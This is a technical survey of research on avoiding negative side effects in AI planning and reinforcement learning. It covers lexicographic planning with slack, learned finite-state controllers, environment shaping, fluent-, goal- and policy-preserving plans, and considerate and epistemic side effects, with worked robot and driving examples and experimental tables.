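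They also compared their method with an agent that maximizes a weighted sum, r − βd, where r is the task reward, d is a measure of the agent's side effects and β is a weight. They adapted this agent from an impact penalty by Krakovna and colleagues, tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9, and used 0.8, which had worked best in training. The weighted-sum agent did poorly with penalties learned from random queries, however many queries it used, but with perfect knowledge of the penalties it was sometimes about as good as the best possible agent. The lexicographic agent did well with penalties learned in the same way, and it is not clear why errors in the penalties hurt the weighted-sum agent so much more. The researchers had to modify Krakovna and colleagues' method for the comparison, so the result is weak evidence against weighted sums in general.

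The robot also needs the right features. In another test in the 2022 article, its state recorded whether it was pushing the box but not the type of surface, and all the feedback methods did worse. Suppose one push in five during training landed on a surface with a penalty of 10. The robot would then learn from feedback to predict a penalty of 2 for every push. It would prefer the ten-step route across the rug, with a predicted penalty of 20, to the fourteen-step detour, with a predicted penalty of 28.

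When the researchers raised the slack from 40% to 100% of the value the algorithm returned, the penalties tended to fall while the time on the task hardly changed. The strict local tolerance does not easily explain this. Driving slowly through a puddle loses one unit, so with γ = 0.95 the tolerance would permit it only if the slack were at least 20. The algorithm could never return a value that large, because even a car that drove slowly all the way would lose less than 20 after discounting. The strict rule would therefore never allow the car to slow down for a puddle. Some of the improvement may have come from cleaner routes of equal length, but the program probably used a looser tolerance than the papers state.

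### Side effects that depend on history

The method assumes that side effects are Markovian, meaning that each penalty depends only on the current state and the action taken there. Suppose a car's owner doesn't mind two splashes on a trip, but a third carries a penalty of 10. A fixed penalty p for each splash would have to satisfy both 2p = 0 and 3p = 10, which is impossible.

The designer could add a record of past splashes to the state. If the road has 20 puddles, recording which of them the car has splashed through multiplies the number of states by 2²⁰, or about a million. But the owner cares only whether the number of splashes is zero, one, two, or more than two, so a memory with four settings is enough.

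*Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) showed how an agent can learn such a memory as a finite-state controller, a small set of nodes with rules for moving between them. The agent translates each step of a trip into a few general observations, such as "puddle, no pedestrians, high speed". Each observation moves the controller to another node, and at the end of the trip the controller predicts whether the side effect was absent, mild or severe.

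The agent learns the rules from complete trips that a person has labelled. The person doesn't have to specify what the nodes stand for. The learning program uses expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating which node the controller was probably in at each step and adjusting the rules so that these estimates fit the labels better.

In the box-pushing task, the side effect was mild if the robot dirtied at most 25% of the rug and severe if it dirtied more. A controller with eight nodes, trained on 75 trips, classified 91.4% of 305 new trips correctly. In the driving task, the side effect depended on how much of the route the car drove fast through puddles and whether pedestrians were nearby. A controller with seven nodes, trained on 300 trips, classified 89.3% of 1,155 new trips correctly.

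To plan, the agent treats each combination of a controller node and an ordinary state as one state. It then solves a linear program that maximizes the task reward while keeping the expected frequency of each type of side effect below a threshold and the total loss on the task within the slack. The slack applies to the whole trip, so the agent can use all of it on one action.

In a small test, the robot can wrap the box in a protective sheet for 5 units, and the slack is also 5. The robot wraps the box under the new method, but under the lexicographic planner it dirties the rug, even when the planner has perfect knowledge of the side effects, because the discount factor of 0.99 gives the planner a local tolerance of only 0.05.

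The next table shows what percentage of 10,000 simulated runs had a side effect in the larger tests, all on 15 × 15 grids. The slack is 20% of the task's value, and the threshold for side effects is zero. The last two rows cover only severe side effects.

| Task and side effect | Task alone | Lexicographic planner with perfect knowledge | Controller method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes, depends on one action | 97 | 97 | 0 |
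| Driving, depends on one action | 100 | 100 | 0.05 |
| Boxes, depends on the whole trip | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| Driving, depends on the whole trip | 100 | 99 | 0 |

History doesn't matter in the first two rows, so the lexicographic planner fails there because of how it divides the slack. These results contradict earlier ones from 2020 and 2022, when Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, who also worked on the 2023 paper, reported success with the same method. A looser tolerance in the earlier experiments would explain the difference, though the tasks and discount factors also differed.

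With a slack of 15%, the controller method found no solution for the boxes. Its threshold of zero is a hard limit, so it returns no policy if it cannot avoid every side effect within the slack. A lexicographic planner always returns a policy, because it only has to minimize the damage. The controller method also requires the designer to supply the list of observations, so the designer must already suspect that puddles and pedestrians matter.

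### Should the task come first?

With a fixed order and a slack, an owner decides how much longer a delivery may take, say two minutes, instead of how many minutes a clean rug is worth. The first decision is probably easier. If the planner enforces the limit properly, the owner also knows in advance how much time the robot will lose on average. The extra computation is modest. In tests by Wray and colleagues on road maps of ten cities, lexicographic planning took 1.1 to 4.4 times as long as planning with a weighted sum.

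A weighted sum can also miss a policy that the owner wants. Add a third route to the larger room, which crosses the edge of the rug in 12 steps. To keep the sums simple, count each route's penalty once, without discounting:

| Route | Cost in time | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Across the rug | 8.03 | 10 |
| Across the edge | 9.19 | 5 |
| Around the rug | 10.25 | 0 |

With a slack of 1.5 for the whole trip and no coin tosses, the robot crosses the edge. No weight on the penalty leads to that choice, because the edge beats the direct route only if the weight is above 0.23 and beats the detour only if it is below 0.21. A robot that may toss coins can do better than either method's fixed choice by taking the detour on about 68% of its trips and crossing the rug on the rest, for an average penalty of about 3.2.

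More recent theory partly supports using a separate reward for each objective. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) identified a condition under which no single reward function can represent an agent's preferences in an MDP, and two rewards ranked by priority are needed. They also showed that optimal policies for strictly ranked rewards keep many desirable properties that they have in ordinary MDPs but lose in constrained MDPs. Allowing slack over the whole trip turns the problem into a constrained MDP, so these results mainly support strict priority without slack.

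A strict order can also waste time. As Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge, the planner will use all the slack even if the improvement is minimal. In their example, raising the slack from 25% to 50% of the task's value reduces the expected penalty by only three units, and many owners would not want that trade. The designer could penalize the robot for using time within the slack, but that requires the kind of weight the method was meant to avoid.

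An agent that has to learn both how to do the task and what to avoid faces other difficulties. Q-learning is a standard method of learning the values of actions by trial and error. Tercan and Prabhu examined versions of it for objectives ranked by priority, which use thresholds, such as "arrive within 30 minutes", or slacks, such as "at most 20% slower than the fastest route". Whether the agent can take a detour and still meet such a limit depends on how much time it has already lost, which its current state may not record. The equation behind Q-learning no longer holds, and some versions never reach the goal. Tercan and Prabhu proposed adjusting the policy directly, with changes that improve one objective without making more important ones worse.

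*Lexicographic Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents learning algorithms with proofs of convergence, but they are for strict priority. According to Tercan and Prabhu, those that learn action values need very small slacks. This objection applies less to the three-step method for side effects, which learns only the penalty and plans with a known model of the task, but the local tolerance still affects that method.

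Putting the task first is unacceptable when the damage is severe. A robot with a slack of two minutes will cause damage if avoiding it would take three extra minutes, whether the damage is a muddy rug or an injured person. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore restrict their method to effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical. Weld and Etzioni chose the opposite order in 1994, letting their strongest constraints override the goal.

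A lexicographic MDP can combine the two orders by ranking avoiding severe harm first, the task second and avoiding mild side effects third. The feedback would then have to distinguish severe harm from mild, as lenient approval does, and the robot would need to learn about severe harm before causing any.

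## Changing the environment instead of the agent, 2021 and 2022

If the rug covers the whole floor, the robot can't learn a route that avoids it, no matter how much feedback its owner gives or how long a delay the owner accepts. But the owner can put a protective sheet over the rug. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein proposed this kind of remedy, which they call environment shaping, in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, and developed it further with Kamar in the 2022 article.

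### The actor and the designer

The method divides the work between an actor and a designer. The actor is the robot, which plans for its task and knows nothing about side effects. The designer is usually the robot's user but could be a program. The designer has a list of permitted changes to the environment, with the cost of each, and knows how bad each side effect is. Neither knows the other's model. They share only a configuration file, such as a map of the room, and some of the actor's routes.

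The designer may not change the actor's starting point or its goal. Two numbers limit the result. The actor's slack, δ_A, is how much worse the actor may do on its task than in the original environment. The designer's tolerance, δ_D, is the penalty for side effects that the designer is willing to accept. The algorithm of Saisubramanian and colleagues runs as follows:

1. The actor computes its best policy for the original environment and shares a number of sample trajectories.
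2. The designer infers from them what the actor does in each state and estimates the penalty. If it is the lowest so far, the designer records the current environment as the best one.
3. If the penalty is within the tolerance, the search ends.
4. Otherwise the designer scores the remaining modifications and selects the one with the highest score. If making no change scores highest, the search ends.
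5. The actor plans again for the original environment with only this modification. If it can't complete its task within the slack, it returns no trajectories, and the designer rejects the modification. Otherwise its new trajectories replace the old ones. Either way, the search goes back to step 2.

The search also ends when no modifications are left. The designer then applies the best one found. The score of a modification ω is

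U(ω) = R(π, E) − R(π, E_ω) − C(ω),

where π is the actor's estimated policy, E is the current environment, E_ω is the environment after the modification, R is the penalty for side effects and C is the cost of the modification. Both penalties are for the same policy, so the score ignores any change in the actor's behaviour. The designer discovers such a change only in step 5.

### Three ways to protect a rug

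In the larger room, the robot needs 10 steps to cross the rug and 14 to go around it. In this example, each trip across the rug carries a penalty of 5, and the rug covers six squares. A sheet or a barrier costs 0.2 per square and moving the rug costs 0.4 per square, close to the values in the researchers' experiments. A barrier two squares wide is enough to block the route. The slack is 25%, or 2.5 steps, and the designer's tolerance is zero.

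| Modification | Cost | Predicted penalty | Score | Steps after replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the route | 0.4 | 0 | 4.6 | 14 |
| Cover the rug | 1.2 | 0 | 3.8 | 10 |
| Move the rug out of the way | 2.4 | 0 | 2.6 | 10 |
| Change nothing | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

The designer tries the barrier first because it has the highest score. The robot finds that its trip would now take 14 steps, more than the 12.5 allowed, so the designer rejects the barrier and tries the sheet. With the sheet, the trip still takes 10 steps and the penalty is zero, so the search ends.

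With a slack of four steps, the robot would have accepted the barrier, and the designer would never have tried the sheet. The owner would have saved 0.8 units on materials but waited four extra steps for every delivery. Delays within the slack are not included in the score.

The penalty recurs on every trip, but the owner pays the cost only once, so Saisubramanian and colleagues let the designer spread the cost over many trips. Laying a new floor for 20 units scores 5 − 20 = −15 for one trip, so it is not worthwhile, but over ten trips it scores 5 − 2 = 3 per trip. The cost and the penalty must be in the same units, so the owner has to decide how many units a clean rug is worth, a judgment that lexicographic planning does not require.

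### What the algorithm guarantees

Saisubramanian and colleagues call shaping admissible if the actor can still complete its task within the slack and its side effects are no worse than before. Shaping is proper if it also brings the penalty within the designer's tolerance. It is robust if the penalty would be within that tolerance for every policy the slack allows.

The algorithm guarantees only admissible shaping. It rejects any modification that would make the agent exceed the slack, and it keeps the original environment unless it finds a modified one with a lower penalty. It can't guarantee proper shaping, because every modification on the list may be too weak, or not worth making for the damage it prevents.

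Even this guarantee assumes that the designer estimates the penalty correctly. Suppose the box hits a vase only if the robot slides at one particular step, which happens on 10% of trips. A designer who sees five trips has a 59% chance of missing the collision, and one who sees twenty has a 12% chance. A designer who misses it might choose a modification that protects the rug and leaves the vase where it is.

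Some modifications don't affect the actor's policy. If the robot's model contains nothing about rugs, covering or moving the rug cannot change its route, provided it always breaks ties between equally good routes in the same way. Saisubramanian and colleagues call such modifications policy-preserving. These modifications need no slack, and the designer's prediction about the actor is correct because its behaviour stays the same. However, the designer doesn't have the actor's model, so it is hard to tell in advance which modifications are policy-preserving.

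A policy-preserving modification may stop working if the actor's policy later changes. Suppose the owner has moved the rug to one side, and a software update then makes the robot prefer a 12-step route along that side, a delay within the slack. The robot will dirty the rug again. Covering the rug with a sheet or removing it protects it on every route, so those changes are robust.

### Testing fewer modifications

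The actor has to plan again for each modification the designer tries, which can take a long time if the actor's model is large. The designer may therefore set a budget of b modifications. Before the search begins, the program compares pairs of modifications and discards the more expensive of any two that would produce similar environments, until b are left.

In their experiments, the researchers measured similarity by the Jaccard distance, which is the proportion of two environments' combined features that only one of them has. If one sheet covers all six squares of the rug and another covers five of them, the distance is 1/6, or about 0.17, counting only the covered squares. With a threshold of 0.2, the program discards the larger sheet because it costs more. If the robot's route crosses the sixth square, the program has discarded the only one of the two sheets that works. Similar environments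 can lead to different side effects, and a search limited by the budget may miss the best modification.

### Experiments

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested shaping in two simulated settings and averaged the results over 100 trials. In the first, a robot pushed a box across a 15 × 15 grid. Each action had a 10% chance of making it slide to the right. Dirtying the rug or knocking over a vase carried a penalty of 5. The designer could choose from 24 modifications, such as covering the rug, moving the vase to a corner or blocking access to both. The slack and the tolerance were both zero.

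After observing at most five trajectories, the designer found a policy-preserving modification that avoided the side effects. A budget of three modifications worked about as well as the full list. The next table shows how many modifications the designer tried in problems where the robot could have avoided the damage by itself.

| Trajectories observed | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
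| Full list | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Budget of three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Designers who observed more trajectories tried more modifications, probably because they saw more of the rare accidents and found that the lowest-cost modification did not prevent them all.

For comparison, another robot learned from 500 approvals and disapprovals of its actions, and it failed to reduce the damage. The test put learning from feedback at a disadvantage, because the robot had no slack and so had to ignore any advice that would lengthen its trip, and because its state didn't include the type of surface. In a short conference version of *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, the slack was 25%, but the state still left out the surface. These results show that shaping can work where the robot's model is poor, but not which method is better when the model includes the right features.

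In the second setting, a car crossed a 25 × 15 grid with potholes. Each move cost 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. Driving fast through a pothole carried a penalty of 2 if it was shallow and 5 if it was deep. The designer could fill potholes for 2 units each, or lower the speed limit in a zone for 0.5 units per pothole. With a slack of 25% and ten observed trajectories, the full list of modifications eliminated the side effects, while a budget of four only reduced them. Raising the slack reduced the damage more than any change in the designer's tolerance did.

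The scores help to explain why slack mattered so much. If the car crosses each pothole once, filling a shallow one scores 2 − 2 = 0, the same as leaving it alone. Filling a deep one scores 3, but a lower speed limit scores 4.5. The speed limit applies to the whole zone, however, so a car that crosses ten squares there loses ten units of time, while the designer gains 1.5 over filling the pothole.

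In the 2021 paper, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also ran experiments with 10 to 300 actors. Modifications are more worthwhile when there are more actors. If ten cars drive through the same shallow pothole, filling it prevents a total penalty of 20 at a cost of 2. But if the actors have different tasks, a barrier that keeps one robot off the rug may send another across it or stop it from reaching its goal. The 2022 article lists such interference as a problem the method does not handle.

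### Feedback or furniture

Shaping doesn't require changing the robot's model, even if the model lacks the features needed to learn from feedback, but the robot must be able to read the updated map and plan again. Shaping can also remove side effects that no policy could have avoided in the original environment. It can prevent damage that depends on the whole trip, which the feedback method in the 2022 article can't handle. For example, a sheet over the rug prevents the hole that repeated crossings would wear in it.

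However, shaping works only where somebody is able and allowed to change the surroundings. A homeowner can roll up a rug, but the owner of a self-driving car usually can't fill the city's potholes. Somebody must also have noticed the damage already, because the designer starts with a measure of the penalty and a list of changes meant to reduce it.

Most of the burden falls on the user, who watches the robot, tries out the changes and pays for them, while the manufacturer that left the rug out of the model pays nothing. Most participants in the 2021 survey were willing to make such changes. But the algorithm assumes that the user has the skills to make every modification on the list and that the robot repeats one task. It does not model users who make mistakes or respond slowly. A permanent barrier around the rug would get in the way if the same robot later had to vacuum it.

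### Environment design before and after

People changed environments to suit machines before anyone applied the idea to side effects. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention that Amazon covered skylights in its warehouses because glare disturbed the robots. In *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, Zhang and Parkes described the general problem of making limited changes to an environment to influence someone's decisions, as a teacher does to encourage good study habits.

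Zhang, Chen and Parkes (2009), in *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, considered an agent that nobody can redesign and whose preferences are partly unknown. After each change to the environment, their program observes the agent's response and rules out preferences that don't fit it. If there are 50 possible sets of preferences and outcomes are worth between 0 and 100, the program comes within one unit of the best achievable outcome in at most 57 rounds. The shaping algorithm makes no such inferences, so a failed barrier on the left of the room gives it no information about a barrier on the right.

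The purpose of goal recognition design is to find out early what an agent is trying to do. In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) measured how far an agent can follow an optimal path before it reveals its goal. If the best routes to the kitchen and the bedroom share their first six steps, an observer may have to wait six steps to tell where the agent is going. A barrier that separates the routes after two steps would shorten the wait.

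*Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) extends this approach to any measure an observer wants to improve, with a preference for solutions that make fewer changes. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) applies environment design to making a robot's behaviour match what people expect. In *EnvHarness* (2026), an AI designer modifies the worlds another agent trains in, for example by blocking some of its actions, but does so to improve training, not to protect the surroundings. Saisubramanian returned to changing the agents' objectives in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024), which studies damage that several agents cause together.

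Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2024), in *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, built more directly on environment shaping, which they criticized for requiring too much human intervention. In their example, somebody asks a robot to water plants under heat lamps and expects it to use a watering pail. The robot uses a hose, the lamps shatter and the greenhouse catches fire. Their program compares a model of what the person expects with a model of the robot. It measures the difference between the final state the person expects and the one the robot's plan produces by the fluents that are true in only one of them. If the owner expects a clean rug and the robot's plan leaves it dirty, the difference is {Clean(rug)}.

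The program then looks for the smallest set of changes that allows the two final states to match and keeps the largest possible difference between them below a limit. Sikes and colleagues compiled much of this search into ordinary planning problems. Their method was roughly four to five times as fast as trying designs one by one in four of five standard domains, and about 1.5 times as fast in the fifth. The largest possible difference covers every plan, including very inefficient ones, so moving the hose farther away doesn't reduce it, and the program has to remove the hose.

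Once the program has a model of the person's expectations, it can choose modifications without asking the person to try them out. However, its model of the robot must also predict the damage. If that model leaves out the dirt on the rug, as the box-pushing robot's does, both final states will contain Clean(rug), and the program will find nothing to change.

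## Side effects in classical planning since 2022

Even if the model includes the dirt on the rug, the planner will ignore it unless the rug is part of the goal. Klassen and colleagues studied this case, where the model is accurate but the goal is incomplete. They thought classical planning had overlooked it because handwritten models rarely contain the fluents that would reveal the harm. They expected the problem to become more pressing once programs learned large, general-purpose models from data.

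Klassen and McIlraith, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, compared the problem of avoiding side effects to the frame problem. In both cases, people leave most things unstated, and a program has to fill the gaps sensibly, often by minimizing change.

### Three ways to count side effects

The simplest count is the number of fluents whose values differ between the start and end of a plan, excluding changes the goal requires. Each such difference is a fluent side effect, and a plan is fluent-preserving if no other plan for the goal has fewer of them.

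This resembles protection by default with PDDL3 preferences, except that it also covers fluents that were false at the start. In the small room, both routes have at least three fluent side effects, because they make At(box, L1) and AtRobot(L1) false and AtRobot(L2) true. Crossing the rug adds a fourth by making Clean(rug) false, so a fluent-preserving planner goes around.

This count covers only the final state, so it misses changes that are undone before the plan ends. Klassen and McIlraith give the example of a shopper who leaves the front door open during a trip to the store and locks it on returning. They suggest counting the changes after every step and adding the counts, either as the main criterion or to break ties between plans. As the main criterion, this sum would penalize long plans. The two pushes across the rug score 5 + 4 = 9, while the four pushes around it score 4 + 4 + 4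 + 3 = 15, so the robot would dirty the rug.

Like equally weighted preferences, a simple count of changed fluents ignores how much each change matters. Klassen and colleagues sought a general way to recognize harm by considering what other agents can still do. For example, a robot may finish its own work while still holding a screwdriver that someone else needs.

A plan has a goal side effect on another agent if the agent could have achieved some goal before the plan, but no sequence of its actions can achieve it afterwards. The designer supplies a list H of pairs, each with a possible goal and the agent that might pursue it, and gives each pair h a weight w(h). The plan's score is

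Σ w(h), summed over the pairs in H whose goal the plan has put out of reach.

A goal-preserving plan has the lowest possible score. If each weight is the probability that a given agent acts next and has a given goal, such a plan maximizes the chance that the next agent can still achieve its goal.

A plan has a policy side effect when an agent's policy would have reached a goal before the plan but fails afterwards. The agent then has to replan, even if the goal is still possible. A policy-preserving plan minimizes the weighted number of policies lost.

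If a plan makes a goal unreachable for an agent, every policy the agent has for that goal also fails, because a policy can only choose among the agent's own actions and no sequence of them reaches the goal any more. However, a plan can make one policy fail while the agent can still reach the goal by another route.

### The truck, the beaver and the raccoon

Klassen and colleagues illustrate this with a robot truck that has to drive to a factory. The truck leaks oil on every square it touches, and animals can't enter an oily square. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. Each of these three goals has a route that the animal would normally take, and all the weights are 1.

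If the truck drives straight to the factory, the oil cuts the animals off from all three goals, so the plan scores 3 for goals and 3 for policies. The truck can clean up to three squares, but it would have to clean four to save all three goals. In one plan, it cleans squares that let the beaver reach the tree and the raccoon reach the fountain by a different route. The beaver still can't reach the wood, so the goal score is 1. The policy score is 2, because the beaver's route to the wood and the raccoon's usual route are both blocked.

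Only the truck, as the acting agent, has to adapt. The animals don't negotiate with it or change their behaviour to help it, whereas a social law would restrict every agent in advance.

### Turning soft goals into ordinary goals

To find such plans with existing planners, Klassen and colleagues used a method from *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (Keyder and Geffner 2014, first published in 2009). A soft goal is a fluent p that earns a utility u(p) if it is true at the end of the plan, but the planner may leave it false. The value of a plan is the total utility of the soft goals it achieves minus the cost of its actions. It seems that a planner must first choose which soft goals to pursue, and with ten soft goals there are 1,024 possible choices.

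Keyder and Geffner showed that an ordinary planner that minimizes cost can do the job. They rewrite the problem so that the planner, after reaching the ordinary goals, takes an action called "end", which rules out any further ordinary actions. It must then account for every soft goal in one of two ways:

- collect(p) costs nothing and is possible only if p is true.
- forgo(p) costs u(p) and is possible only if p is false.

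The cost of the rewritten plan is therefore the cost of the original plan plus the utility of every soft goal the original plan misses. This equals the total utility of all soft goals minus the value of the original plan. Since the total utility is the same for every plan, the rewritten plan with the lowest cost corresponds to the original plan with the highest value.

Suppose a clean rug is worth 3 and each push costs 1. Crossing the rug has a value of 0 − 2 = −2, and its rewritten plan costs 2 + 3 = 5. Going around has a value of 3 − 4 = −1, and its rewritten plan costs 4 + 0 = 4. Both methods choose the detour.

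Keyder and Geffner tested the compilation on problems from the 2008 International Planning Competition. The best planner designed for soft goals had solved 71 of 180 problems optimally, while an ordinary planner solved 78 of the rewritten ones. In another test, of planners that don't guarantee optimal plans, an ordinary planner found the best plan or tied for it on nearly nine in ten of 110 problems. A planner could collect or forgo ten soft goals in 3.6 million different orders, so Keyder and Geffner fixed one order to keep it from searching through equivalent plans.

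### Preserving fluents, step by step

The fluent-preserving compilation treats the initial value of each fluent outside the goal as a soft goal. A problem with three fluents shows how it works. The fluents are Delivered, Clean (for the rug) and Open (for a door). Only Clean is true at the start, and the goal is Delivered. The robot has four actions:

- "Cross" takes the box over the rug, which adds Delivered and deletes Clean.
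- "Open the door" adds Open.
- "Go through the door" requires Open and adds Delivered.
- "Close the door" deletes Open.

The compilation then changes the problem as follows:

1. It adds the fluents Ended, Noted(Clean) and Noted(Open), all false at the start. Delivered needs no such record because it is part of the goal.
2. It gives the four original actions an extra precondition, that Ended is false.
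3. It adds the action "end", which requires Delivered and makes Ended true.
4. It adds two actions for each of the other fluents, both possible only after "end". "Same" requires the fluent to have its initial value and costs 0, and "changed" requires the opposite value and costs 1. Either one adds the Noted fluent.
5. It replaces the goal with Ended, Noted(Clean) and Noted(Open), and makes every action free except the "changed" ones.

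These are the main candidates:

| Robot's actions before "end" | Check on Clean | Check on Open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| cross | changed | same | 1 |
| open the door, go through | same | changed | 1 |
| open the door, go through, close the door | same | same | 0 |

The planner chooses the last plan, and the robot carries out only the part before "end". Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues prove in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* that the optimal plans for the rewritten problem correspond to the fluent-preserving plans for the original.

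Because the robot's own actions have no cost, the planner would choose a thousand-step detour to keep one fluent unchanged. Klassen and colleagues list action costs among the factors future work should consider.

### Preserving other agents' policies and goals

For policies, the designer describes each one by a goal and a plan that reaches it. Suppose a housemate wants hot water and plans to take the pan from the cupboard, fill it and heat it. Regression, the calculation of what must be true before a step, gives the conditions under which the rest of this plan still works:

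| Remaining steps | What must be true |
|---|---|
| none | the water is hot |
| heat | the pan is full |
| fill, heat | the housemate is holding the pan |
| take, fill, heat | the pan is in the cupboard |

The policy still works if any one of these conditions holds when the robot has finished. The compilation therefore adds a zero-cost action to check each condition, and an action with cost w(h) that can always be used instead. If the robot leaves the pan full, the housemate only has to heat it. If the robot leaves it empty in the sink, none of the conditions holds, so the plan must include the action with cost w(h).

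For goals, the planner has to find out whether any plan would work for the other agent. The goal-preserving compilation makes it do so within one long plan. In the truck's case, such a plan looks like this:

1. The truck drives to the factory and cleans three squares.
2. A "clone" action copies the value of every fluent.
3. The beaver walks to the tree, and the planner takes the free check for that goal.
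4. A "reset" action restores the copied state. The beaver can't reach the wood, so the planner pays 1.
5. After another reset, the raccoon walks to the fountain, and the planner takes the free check.

Only the truck's part of the plan is meant to be executed. The animals' walks prove that the animals can still achieve their goals, and the resets keep one animal's walk from affecting the next.

### What the experiments found

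Klassen and colleagues tested these ideas on the truck problem and on adaptations of three standard domains, in which they made each aircraft, painting robot or hoist a separate agent. The table shows how many of the listed policies and goals each kind of plan put out of reach. The researchers scored policy-preserving plans only on policies and goal-preserving plans only on goals.

| Problem | Policies / goals listed | Standard planning | Fluent-preserving | Policy-preserving | Goal-preserving |
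|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck and animals | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Aircraft, a | 5 / 2 | 4 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Aircraft, c | 7 / 4 | 3 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Floor painting, a | 4 / 2 | 4 / 0 | 3 / 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Floor painting, c | 8 / 4 | 8 / 1 | 5 / 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Storage, c | 7 / 4 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 0 | 3 | 0 |

Preserving fluents often did not help the other agents. In the truck problem, it reduced the number of changed fluents from 17 to 13, but the animals still lost all three goals. Every oily square counts the same, so the planner does not prioritize cleaning the squares the animals need. In the two aircraft problems in the table, two fewer fluents changed, but the other aircraft were no better off. In the first floor-painting problem, the number of changed fluents fell from 6 to 2, but another robot lost a goal it would have kept under standard planning.

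Across the ten distinct problems, standard planning broke 40 of the 52 listed policies, fluent-preserving plans broke 33 and policy-preserving plans broke 11. The evidence for goal-preserving plans is more limited. They reduced lost goals from six to one, but standard planning caused no lost goals in seven of the ten problems. Klassen and colleagues present the tests as a proof of concept and warn that the results depend heavily on the domain.

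The extra protection slows planning. In the truck problem, planning took 0.5 seconds without any protection, 6.5 seconds with policy-preserving plans, 20.2 with fluent-preserving plans and 38.0 with goal-preserving plans. The last figure comes from a different planner, because goal-preserving plans require copying a state. Copying uses effects that depend on the state, which the planner used for the others couldn't handle. Irrelevant objects also slowed the programs down. When Klassen and colleagues tripled the number of objects in a storage problem without changing the task, the time to find a fluent-preserving plan rose from 7 seconds to 163.5, and compilation time rose from one second to about 50.

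### Taking turns, and only one turn ahead

The method assumes that the other agents wait until the acting agent has finished. If a truck cleaned up at the end of its trip, a beaver that wanted to cross during the trip would not benefit.

It also considers only one future goal at a time. Suppose two housemates each want an omelet and the robot leaves a single egg. The planner tests both goals from the same copied state, so both pass, even though only one housemate can have an omelet. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) describes a robot that considers the expected cost of its own later tasks. In one example, a robot must clear a red region to make room for a block. If it plans only for the current task, it moves the block already there into the blue region, then has to move it again when the next task needs that space. The anticipatory robot moves it to the white region instead, at a small extra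 cost. Such planning would help the housemates only if the robot also considered other agents' tasks and the order in which they might come.

The vocabulary also limits the method, since the planner can't protect a vase if no fluent records whether it is broken. The method also needs a good list of goals. Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot might disrupt its surroundings even more to preserve the listed goals, at the expense of unlisted ones. Someone could also reverse the method to restrict other agents on purpose.

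### Being considerate, and what others believe

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, extended the idea to reinforcement learning, where they could also count side effects that delay a goal without preventing it. When the agent finishes its task in state s′, it receives γα Σ P(V) V(s′) on top of its own reward. Each V gives the reward that somebody else can expect from s′ onwards, P(V) is the probability that V is the right one, and α sets how much weight the agent gives to others' reward. In one kitchen test, cooking with peanuts contaminates the room. An agent that considered only its own future tasks took one step to clean up, which left the kitchen unsafe for the next cook, who had an allergy. The considerate agent took two steps and disinfected the kitchen. In another test, raising α first led the agent to return a shared key with little loss of its own reward,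 but at a larger α it also carried materials for the next agent, and the average reward of the two fell. The agent may also put off finishing its task if it expects a penalty at the end, and it may do harm if the designer's estimates of what others want are wrong.

People can also be worse off because of what they know or believe. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines epistemic side effects as changes to anyone's knowledge or beliefs that the objective did not specify. In the experiments, V depends on what a person has observed as well as on the state of the kitchen. A robot that ignores the person puts all the dishes and utensils in the nearest cupboard. A person who looks for the dishes in their old place then loses 7 units of reward, or never finds them if they check only one cupboard. With the new method, the robot gives up 4 units to put everything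 back where the person expects it. It also walks around a "Wet Floor" sign instead of knocking it over, because the person would otherwise believe that the floor was dry, and slip. In a third case, the robot closes a cupboard so that the person doesn't see and eat expired food. Knowing less helps the person here only because they can't see that the food has expired. The method penalizes a false belief only if it lowers the person's expected reward. The researchers wrote the possible human policies by hand.

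### Learned models as a hazard

All these experiments used handmade models that already contained the relevant fluents. In 2022, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, warned that people will find it harder to write complete goals for models they didn't build. They describe six ways in which a goal can turn out incomplete. Applied to a robot and a rug, these are:

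- The owner doesn't think of the rug.
- The owner misunderstands a fluent, such as how small an object must be to count as "small".
- The owner doesn't know that the model has a fluent for the rug.
- The model has no such fluent.
- The model wrongly predicts that the rug will stay clean, and the owner relies on this.
- The owner expects the robot to know, as a person would, that it shouldn't dirty rugs.

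Somebody who writes a model by hand has to choose its fluents and think about what each action does. Several of these mistakes become more likely when an owner skips that work by downloading a learned model. But a learned model may include fluents that its user would never have thought of, which a planner can use to avoid unnecessary changes. This works only if the learning program records more than the effects that matter for one task, and Klassen and colleagues urged researchers to pursue that kind of learning. They also asked for safety benchmarks, since the standard competition problems are written on the assumption that both the state description and the goal are complete.

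Since then, researchers have begun using large language models, the programs behind chatbots, to write planning domains. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) tested twenty of these models and found that some could write missing actions for a domain. In *SPAR* (2025), a language model writes a domain for flying robots from ordinary-language descriptions, some of them incomplete, before there is a particular problem to solve. The domain and the goal therefore no longer have to come from the same person, as Klassen and colleagues had feared.

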